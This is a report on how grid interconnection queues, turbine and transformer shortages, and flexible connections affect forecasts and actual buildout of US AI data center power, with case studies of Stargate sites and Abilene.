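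In its summary, Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, up from a little over 100 MW in 2025. Total US AI capacity would rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW. Epoch AI cautions that the forecast does not model supply bottlenecks in detail and that growth on this scale may not be feasible. The forecast is best read as an estimate of how much power developers will want if nothing constrains them.

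Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in July 2025 that US AI would need at least 50 GW of power by 2028. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) bases this partly on outside forecasts, including the RAND Corporation's forecast of 117 GW worldwide, and on the US share of the world's data center power use, which is almost half. The company expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of competitors doing the same, training alone would take 20 to 25 GW.

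The paper lists connection waits of four to six years for power plants as an obstacle, but the 50 GW figure does not account for them. This is because the paper argues for faster permits and connections, and the figure is what the country would need if the government removed the obstacles. So far, plans for single sites are smaller. The largest planned data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) will have about 2.3 GW of computing equipment in 2028, or roughly 3 GW with cooling and other overhead.

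The best-known forecast of this kind is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In a supplement to the scenario, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) modeled how many AI chips the world could make. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold, limited by memory supply and the packaging step that joins memory to processors. Together, these gains would increase the world's AI computing power about 2.25-fold a year.

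Dean estimates power demand only at the end of the forecast, from what the projected chips would draw. By December 2027, the leading company would use about 10 GW and AI in the US about 50 GW, which he notes would be around 3.5% of US generating capacity. That percentage doesn't show whether the power can reach particular sites by a particular date.

Critics soon raised this point. Dave Friedman, a blogger, calculated that the leading company would need 70 GW, but a reader pointed out that he had counted all the world's chips instead of the company's share. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, made a better version of the objection, writing that the forecast leaves out the permits, disputes and delays involved in getting power, and that most planned grid expansion is already "allocated or queued". Other commenters replied that AI companies are rich enough to outbid other industries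 or buy out their contracts, or could build power plants off the grid.

Outbidding other electricity users would help only to a limited extent, because the power becomes available where the old customer was and few customers use enough to matter. Even aluminum smelters, among the biggest, mostly draw about a gigawatt or less, so the leading company would have to replace about ten of them. Off-grid plants avoid the utility's queue but still need turbines, transformers and permits. The critics are right that the forecast skips a step, but that alone doesn't show how much lower its numbers should be.

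### Forecasts that include a delay

A few forecasters have estimated how much planned capacity will be late. The IEA compared the locations of planned data centers with local grid congestion and connection times, and found that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of the US capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. The shortfall includes delays and cancellations of every kind, so grid constraints account for only part of it.

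Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, treats delay as growing with project size. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. As a best guess, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next, so the delays add up. Under this forecast, a trillion-dollar computing cluster arrives around 2035, instead of around 2030 as on current trends. The article does not count the grid queue separately, and a long wait for power could add to its estimated delays.

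| Forecast | Main result | Treatment of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | About 8 GW for one run by 2030 | Caps supply at existing forecasts |
| Dean, April 2025 | 50 GW for US AI by December 2027 | Ignores it |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | At least 50 GW for US AI by 2028 | Names it as an obstacle but leaves it out of the number |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | More than 50 GW for US AI by 2030 | Ignores it |
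| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Trillion-dollar cluster in 2035, not 2030 | Adds delay, but not for the queue itself |
| IEA | About 20% of planned world capacity at risk of delay | Adds delay for grid constraints |

### How much computing a delay costs

When capacity is growing quickly, even a short delay makes a large difference at a given date. Suppose a company has 1 GW of AI capacity at the start of 2027 and plans to double it every ten months. The record for power capacity at a single data center has grown at that rate since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. By the start of 2029, the company would have 5.3 GW. If all its new capacity connected a year late, it would have 2.3 GW, less than half of what it planned. If the new capacity connected two years late, the company would still have only 1 GW.

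The loss depends heavily on the growth rate. At the 15% a year in the 2024 estimate, a one-year delay would reduce the company's power by only 13%. Calculating the loss in power is safer than calculating it in computing, which overstates the loss because a data center that opens late can install newer and more efficient chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, and at that rate a one-year delay would cut computing by a factor of 3.3.

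A constant delay postpones growth without slowing it. The company in the example reaches 5.3 GW a year late and then continues to double every ten months. Growth slows only if waits keep getting longer, as they do in the lead-time forecast, so a forecaster needs to know both how long waits are and whether they are getting longer.

A forecast should add only the part of the connection wait that outlasts the project's other steps. Anthropic notes that most permits must be in place before construction starts, but that a connection can be arranged while the data center is being built. If a gigawatt-scale site takes two years to build and its connection takes three, the queue delays the site by one year. If the chips are also a year late, the queue adds no further delay. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and chip packaging as bottlenecks alongside gas turbines, transformers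 and grid connections, and the slowest of these determines when a site can start operating.

### One late site and a late industry

The 2.3-fold loss applies only if all new capacity is late. If the industry plans ten equal sites for the same year and one misses its date, new capacity that year is 10% below plan, or below by a smaller amount if the owner can install the chips somewhere else. If total AI capacity were a fifth below plan on some date, the industry would be about three months behind schedule, assuming capacity doubles every ten months.

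Delay at a single site can still hurt the company it was built for. In November 2026 the largest AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, and the next largest, xAI's Colossus 2, had about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI. If the Indiana site had been late, the largest AI data center would have been only about 9% smaller, but Anthropic would have been without its biggest site while xAI still had Colossus 2.

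Companies have good reason to look for another site when one is late. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centers and finds that how soon they get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Switching sites works when the cause is local, such as one overloaded line. It works less well when a whole region stops approving connections, as Texas did in August 2026, and hardly at all when every developer is waiting for the same transformers. The number to look for in a forecast is therefore the share of planned capacity that will be late at the same time, which is hard to estimate from the wait at one utility.

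### Training across many sites

A large training run has usually needed its chips close together, which makes it more vulnerable to a single late connection than other AI work. Companies can answer users' questions and run small experiments wherever there is power. If they could also split a large training run among distant sites, they would no longer need one utility to provide several gigawatts.

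Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, sets out a design for a 10 GW training run. The summary mentions a dozen sites, but the worked example uses 23, each beside an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The sites lie between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect them.

Each site would hold a full copy of the model. Training processes data in large batches and updates the model after each one. Each site would process part of every batch and calculate how the model should change. The sites would then exchange and combine their results, update their copies and start the next batch.

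The exchange must be fast, or the chips will sit idle. The researchers imagined a run of about 100 days with 1.8 million updates, which allows 4.8 seconds per batch. They wanted the exchange to take no more than 5% of that, or about 250 milliseconds. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Most of the exchange time is spent sending the data, which requires links with about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen the run by at most five days.

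Companies have already tried the method on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a much smaller model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. By December 2025, Microsoft and Google were building linked gigawatt-scale sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

The October researchers still expected companies to build bigger single campuses first. A network of sites has more parts that can fail and is harder to program, and its owner must get permits and find skilled workers in many places. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need constant communication between chips. The researchers expected companies to split a training run across sites only when they could not get enough power at one, which the researchers thought would happen mainly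 above 10 GW.

The design makes connections easier to get, but each site still needs one. The article reports that requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process, and all 23 sites are larger than that. The gas plants have spare capacity because they run mainly when demand is highest, so the data centers might have to cut their use at those times. The researchers concede that these plants are unlikely to have that much power available.

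Spreading a training run across sites reduces the damage from any one delay. If two of the 23 sites were late, the run could start with about 90% of its power. A single 10 GW campus without its connection could not start at all unless it had its own power plant. But spreading out does not create new supply. The 8 GW figure in the 2024 estimate is already based on a network of sites, so a forecaster who adds distributed training to it counts the same power twice.

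## How developers get around the wait, and what has been built

A developer that can't wait for a full grid connection has two main options. It can generate its own power, or it can connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is short of capacity.

### Power plants on site

Elon Musk's company xAI generated its own power in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Works in Progress, its data center there could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines and planned to keep them as emergency backup after the utility upgraded the connection. Ostrovsky reports that the company got a 140 MW data center running in 122 days.

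Larger projects are now doing the same. Stargate is a $500 billion data center program by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. At least three of its seven US sites will use on-site gas plants to avoid the queues, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Utilities increasingly require large technology companies to bring their own power or a supply contract before connecting them, according to the University of Houston.

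Developers can afford this because power is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay from a technology podcast, puts power generation at about 7% of the total and argues that paying double for faster delivery could easily be worth it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that Stargate's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, cost $31.2 billion. An efficient gas plant costs about $2,500 per kilowatt, so one large enough to power the whole campus would cost about $3 billion, or about a tenth as much.

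Boswall's *The Value of Connection* estimates that connecting a year earlier is worth £1.5 million to £1.8 million per megawatt in Britain, or roughly $2 billion for a 1 GW site. If American developers value time similarly, a $2.5 billion gas plant is worth building if it lets the site open a little more than a year sooner.

### Where on-site power falls short

Gas turbines are scarce. At just two Stargate sites, in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, developers plan to run 4.2 GW of data centers on their own gas plants, compared with the 6.3 GW of gas plants planned for the whole US grid in 2026. The Dwarkesh essay argues that higher prices would solve the shortage. Turbine makers invest about $5 billion a year, so if AI companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of plants, the extra money would cover 20 years of that investment. But manufacturers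 need time to build factories and train workers, so the money would increase supply more in 2030 than in 2027.

A site with its own turbines still needs transformers to adjust the voltage. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformer delivery times had reached two to five years by June 2024, up from less than one year in 2020. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

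Gas turbines also need air permits because they emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease. According to Ostrovsky, xAI's turbines lacked pollution controls, and levels of the gas spiked in nearby Memphis neighborhoods. The need for permits can also expose an off-grid site to the same politics as the queue. Texas's 2026 pause on environmental permits applied even to data centers with their own power plants.

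Reliability is another problem. A grid can replace a failed plant with any of hundreds of others, while a campus with ten equal turbines loses a tenth of its power when one breaks down. The owner has to buy spare turbines or let some chips stop. The campus may also depend on a single gas pipeline. Works in Progress calls off-grid power a temporary solution for these reasons and because grid power is cheaper on average.

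### Connections that allow cuts

Utilities build grids to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest. A new data center that draws full power in those hours may need new lines and transformers, but one that can use less then may be able to get a flexible connection, which lets it connect before the upgrades are ready or without them.

The best-known estimate of its potential comes from Norris and colleagues at Duke University, who studied 22 regions that together serve 95% of US peak demand. For each region, they took the highest demand that planners already prepare for in each season. They added a constant new load to the region's hourly demand and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep the total below that peak. A larger load needs more cuts, so they could find the largest load that kept the cuts within a chosen limit.

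| Share of the new load's energy cut each year | Load the US could add (GW) | Of that, in PJM | Of that, in ERCOT | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 | 17.8 | 10.0 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 | 23.6 | 14.7 | 2.5 hours |

A simplified example shows why such small cuts make room for so much new load. Suppose a region can serve 100 GW, and existing demand exceeds 95 GW in only 40 hours a year, by an average of 2.5 GW. A new, constant 5 GW load would have to cut its use by half on average during those 40 hours, but could run at full power for the rest of the year. The cuts would reduce its annual energy use by 0.23%.

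Works in Progress describes the 0.25% limit as disconnecting for 22 hours a year, but that figure assumes complete shutdowns. Norris and colleagues found that at least half of the new load could keep running in nearly 90% of the affected hours, so the cuts must be spread over at least about 40 hours a year.

### What the cuts would cost

A data center can keep its computers running during a cut by switching to batteries or backup generators. Batteries that last four hours cost about $1,300 per kilowatt, according to Works in Progress, or roughly $1.6 billion for a campus the size of the one in Abilene. That is about half the price of a gas plant, and four hours is more than enough for an average cut.

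Letting the chips stop would be far cheaper. If everything at Abilene stays useful for five years, a year of its use is worth about $6 billion, so losing 0.25% of it would cost about $16 million. But while developers can pause a training run, users expect answers at once. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that answering users takes 60% of the energy an AI model uses in a year.

Customers also pay for reliability. According to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*, even the lowest grade of data center must run 99.671% of the time, which allows about 29 hours of downtime a year. The equivalent of 22 hours of shutdown would use up most of that. Goldman Sachs argues that this standard is out of date for AI, where speed and scale matter more than perfect uptime.

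### Spare power plants, crowded lines

The Duke estimate's largest weakness is that it omits transmission. It shows that a region's power plants could serve the new load in most hours, but not that the lines to a particular site could carry the power. If a 500 MW campus sits at the end of a line with room for 300 MW, that line may be overloaded on an ordinary afternoon as well as at the yearly peak. The campus would then need cuts far larger than 0.25%, or a new line.

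The estimate also ignores how long power plants take to start and how quickly they can change their output. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can do without new plants and lines. In Texas, 1% cuts would allow 14.7 GW, far less than the 474 GW requested but several times what large loads there were using in March 2026.

Some practical evidence suggests that data centers can cut their power use. Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the US Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. In a 2012 study, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centers could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Both kinds of reduction are much easier than cutting a gigawatt campus's load in half on request. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. The flexible options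 in Texas's Batch Zero and in PJM's new rules for co-located sites will be a harder test.

### Is power the bottleneck?

Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky has since made a similar case. A company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, even at a high price, and xAI has shown how quickly a company can get it.

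Others see power as the main limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls it the most binding constraint on US computing, though the paper takes this as its premise. Chris Gillett, who wrote the Works in Progress article, argues more narrowly that the US has enough electricity for its data centers and that the bottleneck is connecting them, along with new power plants, to the grid.

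Gillett and Epoch AI's writers partly agree. Ostrovsky accepts that AI companies have been "bottlenecked by connection points to the grid" and adds that they responded by generating their own power. Gillett accepts that they can do this, but considers it a stopgap that is more expensive and less reliable than the grid. The two sides still disagree about how far on-site power can grow. If turbine makers can supply tens of gigawatts within a few years, the queue mostly raises the cost of data centers; otherwise, it also limits how many open.

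A scenario from the research firm Rhodium Group gives some support to the second possibility. Data center demand is high in this scenario, but equipment backlogs, queues and permitting prevent much new generation from opening by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants run more. Most of their extra power can reach data centers only through the grid, so a shortage of new plants makes grid connections more valuable.

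A developer can pay extra for turbines but can't simply buy an earlier place in the interconnection queue, which Gillett wants to change.

### Auctioning places in the queue

Under Gillett's proposal, grid operators would set up small "fast-track clusters" and study them several times a year. Developers with projects in the regular annual cluster could bid for a place, and the highest bidders would get in, up to a fixed number. MISO, PJM and SPP have proposed or adopted fast tracks, but officials choose the projects by scoring them. Gillett argues that bids would work better because developers know things that officials don't, such as whether the neighbors are likely to fight the project, and a developer with a doubtful project would not pay much for speed.

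Marginal Revolution's *Works in Progress* (2026), a post on an economics blog, endorses the idea and says that a better queue order would connect more power even if the process were no faster. Boswall proposes something similar for Britain, where only about 20 GW of the roughly 50 GW of data centers in the transmission queue have reached a final investment decision. Boswall expects a place one year earlier in the queue to sell for about £1.3 million per megawatt, and would use the money to expand the grid.

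That price is more than 25 times the $50,000 per megawatt of security required in Batch Zero. The two markets differ, but the gap suggests that deposits the size of Batch Zero's deter casual applicants without identifying which serious ones value speed most.

An auction decides who connects first, but the winners still need the same lines and transformers. AI companies could also outbid factories and housing developments that matter more to the local area, so regulators might have to reserve some capacity for those projects. Gillett concedes that faster connections for power plants would not come soon enough if AI is a race between countries, so the article also recommends flexible connections for data centers.

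### What has been built

AI companies' total data center capacity has so far grown faster than expected, which suggests that the queue isn't stopping their growth. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers had about 30 GW of capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. In 2024, Epoch's researchers had expected about 30 GW for AI in the US alone by 2030.

The first figure is global and the second covers only the US, so the US had not already reached the 2030 figure by the end of 2025. If the US has almost half of the world's AI capacity, as it does of data center capacity in general, it had about 15 GW by then. Even starting from the 5 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI estimated earlier that year, US capacity would reach 30 GW in early 2028 if it doubled every year.

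The global estimate is weak evidence about the grid, though, because it comes from chip sales. Epoch AI adds up the power needs of the chips sold by the five largest makers and multiplies by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. The estimate can't show whether power has kept up with chips, because a chip stored in a warehouse until a data center has power for it would still count as capacity.

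Records for individual sites come from satellite images, permits and company statements, so they are better evidence of what is running. But the ten-month doubling in the largest site's power capacity reflects only projects that succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how many others are late.

Stargate is a useful check because Epoch AI has tracked all its US sites, including those that have barely started. This was their state in April 2026:

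| Site | Planned capacity (GW) | Main source of power | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and the grid | 0.3 GW running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas | Roof going onto the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Mostly new plants and storage built by the developer | Steel frame and roofing |
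| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 70% solar, wind and batteries | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | The local utility, plus batteries | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 | Probably the grid | Some land cleared |

Epoch AI projects that the sites will total more than 9 GW in 2029. By November it estimated that Abilene had reached its full 1.2 GW, but the other 8 GW or so is still mostly in planning. More than half of the total is at the Shackelford, Doña Ana and Milam sites, whose developers intend to supply most of their own power. Opening those sites on time will therefore depend more on turbines and other equipment than on the large-load queue.

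### How to tell what is holding up a site

Companies seldom explain why a data center is late, and several things can go wrong at once. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, describes an announcement as a claim on power, land, equipment, cooling, a connection and political permission. Each missing piece tends to leave different signs:

| Cause of delay | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
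| Grid connection | Finished buildings or delivered chips without power, temporary turbines, or an opening date that depends on a substation or line |
| Chips | Power and cooling ready, but empty computer halls |
| Construction | Power available, but unfinished buildings or missing cooling equipment |
| Finance | A tenant or lender pulls out, and work slows or never starts |
| Permits | Land and equipment ready, but no permission to build or to run turbines |
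| Local opposition | Bans, lawsuits or protests, often before construction |

Temporary turbines at a data center show that the grid connection would have come too late, but they may also have kept the data center from being delayed, as in Memphis.

Some setbacks that look like power problems have other causes. Shares of Fermi, a startup planning a large gas-powered AI campus in Texas, fell 34% in one day in December 2025. Latitude Media reports that a prospective tenant had ended a $150 million deal to help pay for construction, which is a financing problem. A faster grid study would not help in Lordstown, Ohio, which has banned future data centers, or at the Michigan site, which faces local opposition.

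### The delay at Abilene

Abilene's 1.2 GW was due by mid-2026, according to The Information. In April, Oracle, which owns the chips there, wrote that 200 MW was running. Epoch AI had thought the figure was higher, and its *Changelog* shows that it pushed back its dates for the third and fourth buildings from April 1 to late May, and for the last two of the eight from July to November.

The grid connection may have contributed to a delay at the third and fourth buildings, but the evidence doesn't show that it did. In satellite images from March 24, the buildings looked complete but did not seem to be fully running. A 200 MW substation served the first two buildings, and the 1 GW substation for the rest of the campus was still nearing completion in January. However, the on-site gas plant also looked complete in March. The first building had taken about three months from its first chip delivery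 to full operation, so two months of apparent idleness could have been the time needed to install and test the computers.

For the last two buildings, construction is the more likely cause. In January those buildings had few or no chillers, the machines that remove heat from the computers. By late July the large substation looked complete while workers were still fitting out the buildings, so power seems to have been ready first. The November opening is Epoch AI's estimate, based on how long the third building took to finish.

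The grid seems to have limited the size of the campus more than its opening date. Oracle's Larry Ellison had said Abilene could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but people involved told The Information that the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years. OpenAI later dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW and moved that capacity elsewhere, though Epoch AI doesn't give the reason. Microsoft has since taken on a 900 MW site next door. If that site opens before the new lines are ready, it will probably have to generate much of its own power.
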